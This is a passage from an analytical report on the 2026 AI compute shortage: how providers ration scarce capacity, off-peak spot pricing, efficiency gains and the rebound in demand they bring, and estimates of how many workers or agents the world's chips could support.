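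SpaceX's 50,000 H200s will be an early test of demand. If SpaceX quickly rents them out at about $5 an hour, plenty of customers still want old chips at a somewhat lower price. If it has to cut the price again while newer chips also go unrented, weaker demand is the more likely explanation.

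## Seeing who is served when capacity runs short

B200 rents rose in autumn 2026 while Anthropic's token prices fell. Most users therefore experienced the chip shortage much more as limits, refusals and weaker answers than as higher token prices. Providers can ration scarce capacity in several ways, which hurt different people.

| Method | What a user notices | Who loses | Advantage for the provider |
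| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher price | A bigger bill | People and companies with small budgets | More revenue from the same chips |
| Usage limits | The allowance runs out | Heavy users | Light users notice nothing |
| Peak-hour limits | The allowance runs out faster at certain times | People whose work can't wait | Cuts use only when chips are short |
| Priority tiers | Slower answers on the standard tier | Users who don't pay extra | Extra revenue at an unchanged standard price |
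| Less reasoning, or a smaller model | Weaker answers, often without any notice | People with hard tasks | Many users don't notice at once |
| Closed sign-ups | A refusal at the checkout | Newcomers | Existing customers keep what they have |
| Withdrawn product | The product disappears | Its users | Frees all of its chips |

Raising subscription prices is a poor way to reduce load, because a higher monthly fee doesn't discourage heavy use. Suppose 90 subscribers each use $5 of computing a month and 10 use $100 each, a total of $1,450. If the provider raises the fee and 30 light users leave, the load falls by $150, or 10%. If it instead caps each subscriber's use at $50, the load falls by $500, or 34%, and 90 of the 100 subscribers see no difference.

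A limit is also easier to reverse than a price rise, which matters to a provider that expects more chips within weeks. The price needed to bring demand down to capacity could be several times the current one, and few companies would want to announce such an increase while competitors are trying to win their customers.

Price does ration use among companies that pay by the token. *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) reports research by the software company Cloudera in which 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans during the year because of token costs. Redesigning can mean switching to a cheaper model, so this doesn't show that 89% used less AI. Employees may face a usage limit because their employer wants to reduce a high bill. *Adobe, Amazon, and Atlassian are telling workers* (Bellamy, 2026) describes three large companies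 setting such limits in July, when one firm's bill had reached $15 million a month.

### Anthropic's limits in spring 2026

Anthropic first tried to move users to quieter hours by offering a reward. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled the usage it allowed outside the busy weekday hours of 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern Time and promised that the extra use would not count towards weekly limits (Anthropic, 2026).

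Before the offer ended, the company also made session allowances run out faster during the busy window. Claude's plans limit usage per five-hour session and per week. *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*, by pforret, records that around 23 March users saw their usage meters jump from 52% to 91% in minutes. On 26 March Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, confirmed the change. The weekly limits stayed the same, so people who could work at other times lost little. Shihipar advised users to move heavy background jobs out of the window, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn't* (2026).

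About 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the rule most affected subscribers to Pro, the cheapest paid plan, while it affected only about 2% of those on the most expensive plan. The effect also depended on location, because the rule applied during the American morning and most of the European afternoon, but from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Tokyo.

In early April Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans to power outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that they could still use Claude through these tools if they paid for what they used. A flat fee is profitable only if most subscribers use much less than their allowance, and an agent that runs day and night uses all of it.

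The peak-hour rule lasted about six weeks. Anthropic removed it for users of Claude Code, its coding agent, and doubled their five-hour limits in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. In the same post, it announced that within the month it would take over all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 GPUs.

In *Starving Genies*, Beck doubts that physical shortage explains such limits. Google and Amazon make their own chips and Anthropic has a preferential supply agreement, yet all three cut limits at the same time. Beck argues that real shortages would hit companies at different times, so the cost of inference is the more likely cause. But these companies depend on the same few makers of wafers and memory, and agents became popular with all their customers at once, so shortages could well coincide. Anthropic's behaviour also fits a shortage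 better, because a company that found tokens too expensive to serve would have no reason to double usage limits at night. Cost probably does explain the ban on outside agents, which applied at all hours.

Other providers reveal less about when they ration. TokenKarma's *Peak Hours and Usage Limits* (2026) quotes official pages from June. In them, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's free limits may vary with "system conditions", and Google says that Gemini's may change without notice because of capacity. Neither company publishes a schedule, so users can't plan around busy hours.

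Subscribers can also misjudge what a plan includes. Anthropic advertised its $100 and $200 plans as giving five and 20 times the usage of Pro, which was true of each session. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lawsuit whose plaintiffs calculate that for one model the weekly allowances are only 3.5 and six times Pro's. If they are right, a Pro-sized weekly allowance costs $20 a month on Pro, $29 on the $100 plan and $33 on the $200 plan. Subscribers to the expensive plans would then mainly be paying to use a lot at once. In November a judge let claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract go ahead, but rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits in the middle of a billing period.

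### Weaker answers and withdrawn products

A provider can also serve more people by giving each of them less computing. Suppose a model writes 4,000 reasoning tokens and a 1,000-token answer. If the provider halves the reasoning, each request needs 3,000 output tokens instead of 5,000, and the same chips can handle about two-thirds more requests. The answer is still the normal length, but it may be worse.

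Many Claude users suspected in April 2026 that Anthropic was degrading its models to save computing. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered Claude's default effort, a setting that affects how many tokens it spends on a task. The company said it had listed the change in its public changelog and denied that it was degrading its models to save computing. Ten days later it blamed engineering mistakes for the decline in Claude Code, but also told Fortune (2026) that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". Outsiders can't tell how much of the decline came from each cause. Lower effort reduces the load on chips whatever the motive, and users who don't read the changelog may not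 know about it.

Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes two similar methods, automatically routing requests to different models and using smaller models by default. Google openly switched free Gemini users to a smaller default model in October.

OpenAI withdrew its video generator, Sora, entirely after first scaling it back to save computing. A software vendor's blog post, *Claude and ChatGPT are getting worse. It's not your imagination*, says that OpenAI closed the Sora app on 24 March, six months after launch, when it cost $1 million a day to run and earned very little. At that month's H100 prices, $1 million a day would rent about 18,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number in Colossus 1. If the blog's figure is right, closing Sora freed a modest amount of capacity, and its low revenue was probably as good a reason to close it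 as the need for computing.

Closing sign-ups protects existing customers completely but turns away people who may have more valuable work to do. Moonshot closed them for Kimi K3 in July, and OpenAI did the same for its $200 plan in September. Customers who are turned away may well sign up with a competitor and stay there.

### How many users run into limits

The most recent figures come from the research firm Futurum, whose analyst Nick Patience published them in November 2026 without giving the sample size or method. Futurum asked companies whether rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days.

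| Service | Companies slowed or blocked |
| --- | --- |
| Claude | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 37% |
| Gemini | 32% |

These numbers don't measure shortage directly. A company that bought a small plan and used it up counts as blocked, even if the provider had chips to spare. A company also counts if one employee hits a limit once. If ten employees each have an independent 9% chance of doing so in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. Claude's customers may also run more coding agents, which use up allowances quickly.

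Surveys of individuals give lower figures. *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026*, based on more than 900 responses from readers of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, found that more engineers were hitting usage limits. The blog halfbuilt, which discusses the results, puts the share of engineers hitting limits at 30%.

Outage reports also suggest that Claude is the most strained service. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives data from Downdetector, a site where users report problems. It defines a disruption day as one on which a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Four large AI apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

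However, the definition exaggerates Claude's share. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025, when it had far fewer users, and those months lower the median used to judge its later days. Software faults can also cause outages. In both sources, Claude's users had the most trouble, which makes sense because its company's demand had exceeded its plans the most. Neither source measures how much work went undone.

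### Research against customers

Customers compete for chips with the provider's own researchers. No lab publishes how it divides its computing, but Anthropic's share filing allows a rough estimate. The company spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens in the first half of 2026. If that spending rose in line with revenue, about $1.7 billion of it came in the second quarter, when the total bill for computing and infrastructure was about $5.6 billion. Serving tokens would then have been only about 30% of the bill in the quarter when Claude Code's peak-hour limits were in force. Most of the rest probably paid for training and research, though some may have covered free users, depending on how Anthropic does its accounts.

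Anthropic could presumably have lifted the limits by giving researchers fewer chips. But subscribers who hit a limit have already paid, so serving them more tokens brings in nothing extra that month, and limiting them loses revenue only if they cancel. API customers pay for every token, at a high margin, so turning them away costs much more. A lab short of capacity will therefore tend to limit subscribers first, then research, and API customers last.

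Reserving chips for research can make sense even for a company that cares only about revenue. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so if it gave every chip to today's customers, it would have little to sell them a year later.

### Labs, clouds and startups

Cloud companies that own chips have to choose between renting them out and using them for their own products. Renting is more profitable when the rent exceeds what a company's products would earn on the same chips, unless the company expects those products to lose customers permanently.

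SpaceX chose to rent out Colossus 1. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, it made up about 45% of the computing capacity that SpaceX and xAI had at the time, and 20 to 25% of what they planned to have. The newsletter suggests that the chips may have been idle because few people used xAI's Grok models. By December, Elon Musk was looking for GB300s to rent for Grok. An owner's decision to rent out capacity can evidently change within months, which is a risk for any company that rents from an AI developer.

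Google, Amazon and Microsoft face the same choice on a larger scale, since all three sell their own AI products. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from them. Patience points out that spreading its contracts across several suppliers protects Anthropic, but gives the large clouds considerable influence over its costs and therefore over the prices its customers pay. But all three have invested in Anthropic, so if they denied it chips, they would lose some of what they gained.

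The leading labs do not yet hold most of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May, and that Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share. These labs have an advantage over startups because they can sign the five-year leases that chip owners prefer. A startup with cash for 18 months can't commit to five years, however good its product is.

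Lambda, one of the smaller cloud companies, has more than 10,000 public cloud customers, but together they bring in only about a third of its revenue, according to The Information. If chips run short, Lambda has more to lose from disappointing one large tenant than from disappointing thousands of small ones.

Credit is also more expensive for the companies that startups rent from. Patience reports that unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, yield around 15%, compared with the 5.75% that lenders charged on most of the loan for Anthropic's TPUs. At Epoch AI's capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, or about $86,000 per accelerator, the higher rate adds roughly 90 cents per accelerator per hour in the first year if the whole sum is borrowed. This is small compared with a B300's rent of over $10 an hour, so a startup's main problem is finding an owner with chips to rent for a short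 period.

VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed organisations with at least 100 employees in September, and 81% of those running AI in production said the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time. Some of this idle time is unavoidable, since a system that serves office workers gets little use at night. But companies also have a reason to keep chips they barely need, because if they give up a reserved chip during a shortage, they may not get another.

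### Moving patient work off the peak

A provider can serve more people with the same chips if some work waits until demand is lower. Zhu works out what a provider would gain by varying the usual 50% discount on delayed work according to how busy its chips are.

In Zhu's model, a provider sells an interactive service at a fixed price π, with a promised speed, and a spot service for work that it may pause as long as it finishes by a deadline. Every 15 minutes it sets a new spot price p and decides how many copies of each model to keep loaded. C is the cost of producing one spot token, including whatever else the provider could have earned with the same capacity. Zhu assumes that the most a buyer would pay for a spot token is spread evenly between zero and π, so a share 1 − p/π of potential buyers will accept the price p. The provider's profit per potential token is therefore

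(p − C) × (1 − p/π)

which is highest at

p = (π + C)/2

When chips are idle, C is close to zero and the best spot price is half the interactive price, which matches what providers charge today. Zhu warns that the match depends on the assumption about buyers.

When chips are busy, half price is too low. Suppose C rises to 0.2π and potential buyers want 100 tokens in total. At half price they buy 50, but the provider has room for only 40 and must refuse a fifth of the work, regardless of whose it is. At the optimal price of 0.6π, they want exactly 40. The provider's revenue rises from 20π to 24π, and the buyers who drop out are those who value the tokens least.

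Letting work wait until a deadline lowers its peak price, because C becomes the cost of the cheapest capacity available before that deadline. On a simulated busy day, the highest spot price for a medium-sized model was 78% of the interactive price when work had to finish within 15 minutes, 68% within an hour and 53% within four hours.

Zhu then simulated a week on 512 accelerators serving three models, with a two-hour deadline for spot work, and compared the results with those of a provider that charges a fixed half price and never moves chips between models.

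| | Fixed price and chips | Varying both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit for the week | $344,100 | $369,800 |
| Interactive tokens that missed the promised speed | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Spot tokens served | 495 billion | 526 billion |
| Average wait for a spot token | 11 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait exceeded by the slowest 5% | 33 minutes | 51 minutes |

Profit rose 7.4%, and spot buyers also gained overall despite the longer waits. On ordinary days profit rose only 2.5%, nearly all of it from pricing. It rose 38% on the day a new model's launch doubled the load on the largest of the three.

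During that surge, the provider failed to serve about 0.6 billion interactive tokens whether or not it varied the spot price. The new model needed more chips, and a higher spot price only frees up chips the model already has, by displacing work that can wait. Moving chips from the medium model to the new one cut the shortfall to 0.01 billion tokens. Spot prices then rose for all three models, so buyers of the small model paid more because of another model's launch.

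In another test, the grid operator cut the site's power to 62% of its normal limit for two hours. The provider kept serving interactive users in full and reduced spot work to 1.2 billion tokens, from 6.9 billion in the previous two hours. A data centre with a flexible-load agreement could meet its obligation this way.

Zhu acknowledges that the 7.4% is more an illustration than a forecast. About half of it comes from avoiding an assumed penalty of five times the token price for each interactive token the provider fails to serve. The model also leaves out prefill, which makes up much of the work for agents. Interactive traffic fills only 49% of the simulated fleet on average, so the simulated provider has more quiet hours to fill than a busier one would.

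Even perfect smoothing would add limited capacity. Spreading the work evenly across a fleet that averages 69% of capacity would raise output by a factor of 1/0.69, or 1.45. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, demand would use up the extra 45% in about four months.

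## Allowing for efficiency gains and the extra use they bring

Better models and serving software can add far more capacity than shifting work to off-peak hours. They also make tokens cheaper, which increases use. An analyst therefore has to estimate both how much computing these improvements save per token and how many more tokens people will want as a result.

### Getting more from the same model

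Some improvements, such as lower numerical precision, leave the model's answers essentially unchanged. Decode spends most of its time moving weights out of memory, so storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the amount of data moved. Rounding the weights can make answers worse, but developers can limit this loss of quality by training the model with rounded weights. Moonshot reported in November 2025 that using four-bit weights trained this way roughly doubled its Kimi K2 Thinking model's generation speed.

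Developers can also round the numbers in the KV cache. Google's researchers found that their method, TurboQuant, could store each number in 3.5 bits instead of the usual 16 without making answers worse in their tests. Epoch AI assumes eight bits for Kimi K2.6, and at that precision a GB200 rack can hold the caches of about 2,900 requests with 128,000 input tokens each. At 3.5 bits, it could hold 6,600. The real gain may be smaller, because Kimi's designers had already compressed the cache in another way.

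Caching saves the most for agents, which reread the same text at every step. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), a physics paper, lists the token costs of a long calculation done with AI agents. Cached tokens made up 97% of the input, which cut the cost at list prices from about $100,000 to $18,000. The provider can reuse a cache only up to the first token that differs from the previous request, so after a small edit near the start of an agent's history, the provider must process almost everything again. OpenAI's agent software therefore adds new material only at the end.

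OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports two further gains from software. The company had GPT-5.6 Sol, then its largest model, rewrite the kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chips), which helped cut the cost of serving by 20%. Sol also improved the small draft model used for speculative decoding, which made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together, these changes would let the same chips produce about 1.4 times as many tokens, or somewhat fewer for requests with long inputs, because a better draft model doesn't speed up the processing of the input (prefill).

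Scheduling software determines which requests share a chip and when they run. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how busy the chips were. An operator whose chips are already busy can't gain nearly that much from better scheduling. But even at peak hours, Microsoft needed only about half as many GPUs after it put short and long requests on separate servers.

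### Cheaper answers from a different model

Much larger savings come from replacing the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, for $33.27, and that three months later GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, scored 84.0% for $1.33. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts Luna's cost per task at about 6% of what similar performance cost a year earlier.

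These are a seller's own comparisons, and they measure what customers pay, which includes the seller's margin. Two models with the same score on one test can also differ a lot on other tasks.

Sparse models such as Kimi K2.6 also save computing. GLM-5.2, another open Chinese model, uses only 40 billion of its 744 billion weights for each token. Matsuoka reports that it matches or beats leading closed models on long coding and agent tasks at about a sixth of the price. Some of that price gap probably also reflects differences in profit margins.

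Routing sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. After its July price cut, Luna cost 4% as much per token as Sol. If 70% of requests are easy, and each would use the same number of tokens on either model, routing them to Luna reduces the average cost to

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.33

of what it would be with Sol alone, which is a threefold saving. If Luna fails on a tenth of the easy requests and Sol has to redo them, the saving drops to 2.5-fold. Making Luna even cheaper would hardly help, because the hard requests already account for most of the cost. Good measurements of what routing saves in practice are lacking, but cheap models are certainly getting more of the work. Matsuoka reports that models priced under $1 per million input tokens handled 18% of OpenRouter's requests in January 2026 and 41% in June.

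*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives a broader measure of prices by tracking the models sold on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026.

| Price per token | Change per year |
| --- | --- |
| At fixed capability, speed and context length | −71% |
| Same model, weighted by use | +11% |
| Average that customers paid | −17% |

The price of a given capability falls because developers release new models. They rarely change the price of a model already on sale. The 11% rise comes from two popular models whose developers ended low introductory prices. Customers also spend much of the saving on better models, so the average price they pay falls far more slowly than the price of a given capability.

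### Gains that the capacity figures already include

Epoch AI's estimate of 20 billion output tokens a second already assumes a sparse model with four-bit weights, a compressed cache and speculative decoding. Multiplying the estimate by the gain from any of these would count that gain twice. Only further improvements, such as OpenAI's new kernels, can raise it.

Better chips can also be counted twice. A 71% fall in price means that a dollar buys 3.4 times as much output of a given quality each year, and by coincidence Epoch AI estimates that capacity also grows 3.4-fold. Faster chips contribute to both figures, so multiplying them overstates growth in the world's capacity for answers of a given quality, at nearly twelvefold a year. On the earlier estimate from Nvidia's results, a dollar buys about 19% more computing power each year. Dividing the gain in output per dollar by 1.19 leaves a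 2.9-fold gain from models and software, and capacity at fixed quality then grows about tenfold a year. Even that is too high if providers also cut their margins.

Matsuoka avoids this problem by assuming that the bytes moved per token fall by 30% a year, a figure that doesn't depend on how fast the chip is. It covers compressed caches and lower precision, but also sparser models and routing to smaller models, so some of the savings come from changing the model. A chip limited by memory bandwidth could then produce 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as many tokens each year as the year before. Matsuoka chose the 30% to fit price trends rather than measuring it.

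### The rebound rule

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. Economists now call it a Jevons paradox when greater efficiency raises the total use of a resource.

Suppose efficiency improves by a factor k, so that each token needs 1/k as much computing, and the price falls in step. If the price elasticity is e, users want kᵉ times as many tokens, so

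change in demand for computing = kᵉ × 1/k = k^(e−1)

For a threefold improvement, this gives

| Elasticity e | Tokens wanted | Computing needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as many | 0.58 times as much |
| 1 | 3 times as many | the same |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times as many | 1.7 times as much |

So efficiency gains reduce the demand for chips if e is below one and increase it if e is above one. Total spending on tokens changes by the same factor as the amount of computing used.

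The rule assumes that providers pass on the whole saving. If efficiency triples but a provider cuts its price only 1.73-fold, users with an elasticity of 1.5 want 2.3 times as many tokens, and demand for computing falls by 24%. During a shortage, a provider may not cut its price at all, because it can use the freed chips to serve people it has been turning away. It may instead raise usage limits, which works like a price cut for subscribers.

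Applying the rebound rule to every efficiency gain also risks double counting. Tokens were getting cheaper while demand grew tenfold a year, so that growth rate already includes the extra use that lower prices brought. The rule should therefore apply only to efficiency gains faster or slower than the past trend.

### How strongly use responds to price

Most evidence on e comes from OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues compared sellers of the same open model, while Zhang and colleagues compared different models after adjusting for capability and speed. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened when OpenAI's two cheaper models were discounted from 27 July to 14 August 2026. The discount elasticities below are calculated from the changes in price and daily tokens.

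| Source | Data | Elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demirer and colleagues | 32,539 daily observations of open models in 2025 | 1.08 to 1.11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11,004 weekly observations of paid models, 2024 to 2026 | about 0.7 |
| OpenRouter, Luna | 90% discount, 13.8 times as many tokens | 1.1 |
| OpenRouter, Terra | 60% discount, 5.6 times as many tokens | 1.9 |

All of these estimates include customers who merely switched, so none is the elasticity of the whole market. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the response that Demirer and colleagues measured doesn't reflect customers' decisions.

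The elasticity of 0.7 probably understates how sensitive demand for a single model is to price. Expensive models may have strengths that the capability score doesn't measure, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. A company facing an elasticity of 0.7 could also earn more by raising its price, so it would be odd for so many to leave their prices unchanged.

The discounts are the closest thing to an experiment. Sol, which stayed at full price, gained only 11%, so general growth explains little of the jump. But Luna and Terra had been available for less than three weeks when the discounts began, and new models often grow quickly without discounts. OpenRouter calculates that about three-quarters of the market share they gained came from other developers, but most of those developers also served more tokens than before, so three-quarters of the added tokens did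 not necessarily come from them. It is unknown how many tokens were generated only because of the discounts.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run but possible over longer periods. A company needs time to write new software and find a budget, and it has little reason to redesign a product around a discount that ends in three weeks. When prices keep falling for years, new uses become affordable.

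The long-run value of e can't be determined from growth over several years, because too much else changed. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenRouter's weekly tokens rose from 12 billion in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. If the 3.4-fold yearly fall in price at fixed capability caused all of that growth, e would be 2.9. If it caused only a 3.4-fold yearly rise, and agents, better models and new customers caused the other tenfold, e would be one. The second case seems more plausible, though it is a guess.

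Over time companies also learn to use fewer tokens per task. Matsuoka describes companies trimming the text they give to models and moving routine work to cheaper ones. Total token use can therefore grow slowly even while companies give AI more to do.

### Why token prices can fall while chip rents rise

On the earnings call where she reported a rise of more than 60% in B300 rents, Nvidia's Colette Kress also said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to 东方财富网. Both can be true because

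revenue per chip-hour = tokens per chip-hour × price per token

Suppose a chip produces 10 million tokens an hour that sell for $1 per million. It earns $10 an hour. If the price falls to 40 cents per million and the chip's output rises to 40 million tokens an hour, it earns $16. The provider can pay 60% more rent for the chip and still keep the same share of its revenue.

Several changes could contribute to a gain as large as fourfold in about six months. OpenAI's software improvements alone give a gain of about 1.4-fold, and providers can produce many more tokens per chip when customers choose smaller models or when more of the input comes from a cache. The required gain is smaller if providers accepted lower margins or still hold leases at the old rents. Kress apparently did not say whether the 60% refers to individual models or to the average token, whose price also falls when customers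 move to cheaper models.

Kress argued that lower prices had increased use so much that demand for computing rose. As evidence, she noted that OpenRouter was processing 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier and 3.5 times as many as three months earlier. But rents would also rise with e below one if demand were growing fast enough for other reasons, such as the spread of agents. Her figures are not enough to separate the two causes, and Nvidia obviously benefits if people believe that efficiency increases chip sales.

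### Whether efficiency ends the shortage

In March 2026 Google publicised TurboQuant, which lets models run with less memory. Shares in memory makers fell because investors briefly thought this might reduce sales. A month later, The Economist reported that demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was still expected to exceed supply for at least three years.

There is some direct evidence that efficiency increases demand. *State of AI* found that when some fast models became very cheap, people used them for so many more tasks that total token use rose. But it also found that many open models priced close to zero attracted little use because they weren't good or reliable enough.

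Either position changes the date of a shortage less than one might expect from the debate. Suppose demand grows tenfold a year, capacity grows 3.4-fold, and a single breakthrough triples efficiency on top of the usual trend. If providers leave prices and usage limits unchanged, the breakthrough delays the shortage by about a year. If they pass on the whole saving, the delay is six months when e is 0.5 and zero when e is 1. When e is 1.5, the shortage begins six months sooner.

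Steady improvement matters more. The table combines the 3.4-fold growth in capacity with Matsuoka's 30% rate and the higher and lower rates also tested there. Demand again grows tenfold a year, starting from 0.56 billion output tokens a second in early 2026.

| Yearly fall in bytes per token | Yearly growth in capacity | Years until demand meets capacity, starting at 20 billion | Same, starting at 3.8 billion |
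| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4-fold | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 15% | 4.0-fold | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 4.9-fold | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 45% | 6.2-fold | 7.4 | 4.0 |

These delays are generous, because moving fewer bytes doesn't help when arithmetic is the limit, as it is for large batches of short requests. Gains may also slow. Matsuoka points out that TurboQuant is already close to the theoretical limit for compressing the cache, and that making models ever sparser eventually harms their answers. But rapid growth in demand may not last, and the efficiency gains would remain if it slowed. Even gains of 15% a year would eventually end a shortage if demand grew less than fourfold a year.

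Efficiency could end the shortage for older capabilities long before it ends the shortage for the best models. Capacity at fixed quality grows about tenfold a year on the estimate above, as fast as the highest figure for demand growth, so there would be enough chips if everyone were content with last year's quality, but many customers want better. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from other developers. Efficiency gains also may not reduce computing, because a developer can use the saving to offer a larger model at the old price.

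Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to small, efficient models while the price of the largest ones rises. Prices in 2026 partly fit that forecast. Willison lists two small models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, at 50 cents per million output tokens. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50, twice the price of Opus 5, and the price of Google's best Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations, according to Tunguz. Later price cuts reversed some of these increases, including Anthropic's in the autumn. But customers who want the newest model often pay more even when it uses fewer tokens. OpenRouter found that costs rose 49 to 92% for users who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, although the new model wrote 19 to 34% fewer output tokens for longer prompts.

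## Working out how much work the capacity can do

To turn capacity into deployment, an analyst has to decide how many tokens a worker uses. If everyone uses the same amount, then

workers supported = output tokens per second × 86,400 / output tokens per worker per day

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table uses Epoch AI's three rates for heavy users: about 1 million output tokens a day at Meta, and 5 or 25 million at Apple's spending limit, depending on the model. It starts from the late-2025 capacity estimates for requests with 25,000 and 128,000 input tokens, and lets both grow 3.4-fold a year.

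| Output tokens per second, late 2025 | Output tokens per worker per day | Workers, late 2025 | Workers, late 2026 | Workers, late 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 billion | 1 million | 518 million | 1.8 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 6 billion | 5 million | 104 million | 353 million | 1.2 billion |
| 6 billion | 25 million | 21 million | 71 million | 240 million |
| 0.5 billion | 1 million | 43 million | 147 million | 499 million |
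| 0.5 billion | 5 million | 8.6 million | 29 million | 100 million |
| 0.5 billion | 25 million | 1.7 million | 5.9 million | 20 million |

The calculation counts people who use AI at work and doesn't assume that AI does their jobs. In the top row, the late-2025 chips could serve 17 times as many people as there are software engineers. In the bottom row, they could serve only about one in eight of the 14 million engineers who use AI every day. The bottom three rows are too pessimistic for agents, which reread most of their input from a cache.

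The top three rows are probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes the chips are busy all night. A fleet that averages 69% of its capacity would support 358 million people instead of 518 million. If racks produce only a fifth of Epoch AI's figure, as they roughly did in SemiAnalysis' tests on shorter requests, the number falls to about 100 million even if the chips are always busy.

The 3.4-fold growth rate is close to the past trend. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At the faster rate for agent workloads in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the bottom row would reach 8 million workers by late 2026 instead of 5.9 million.

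By late 2027 the number of workers in the top row exceeds the world's workforce, but only because the table holds each worker's use constant. If use per worker triples every year, the number of workers supported grows just 13% a year. Whether there is enough capacity for AI to spread therefore depends at least as much on how heavily existing users use it as on how many chips are added.

### Subtracting training and research

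Developers need some of the chips for work other than inference. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and used about 44% of them for inference. If the same share of chips went to inference here, the 518 million workers in the top row would fall to 228 million, and the 1.7 million in the bottom row would fall to 760,000.

Subtracting only the training runs of released models would be a mistake. The researchers Denain and Wu, who used the share filings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, point out that before the final run, a developer runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases.

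The capacity estimate leaves out 60% of the world's computing power. Adding it back roughly cancels this reduction, since 6 / 0.4 × 0.44 = 6.6 billion tokens a second. The unadjusted table is therefore a fair estimate for the world as a whole if OpenAI's split is typical.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Nobody publishes how the owners of the rest divide it between training and inference.

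### Counting agents as workers

The same capacity can be expressed as the number of workers whose tasks AI could do itself. Epoch AI tried this for OpenAI, starting from an estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then tried two estimates of how many tokens correspond to a day of human work.

The first estimate is based on how fast people think. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million "digital workers".

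The second method counts finished tasks. METR, a research group, tests models on software tasks that it has also timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which scales to 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the capacity would support 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

Epoch AI combined the results of the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The second method is more convincing because it measures results, but it covers only software tasks. A model can translate a page with far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a person's thoughts while translating it, so the number of tokens needed to match a person's work varies a lot between jobs. The estimate also applies only to tasks that the model can do.

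If a person's daily work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, the world's capacity of 6 billion tokens a second would do the work of 65 to 650 million people on such tasks. This range overlaps with the number of people the same capacity could assist, because an agent doing a programmer's work for a day uses about as many tokens as a programmer who relies heavily on agents.

A newer estimate starts from memory instead of tokens. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) takes the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027 and calculates how many GB300s it could equip. Epoch AI estimates that these could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion if the agents run on cheap models.

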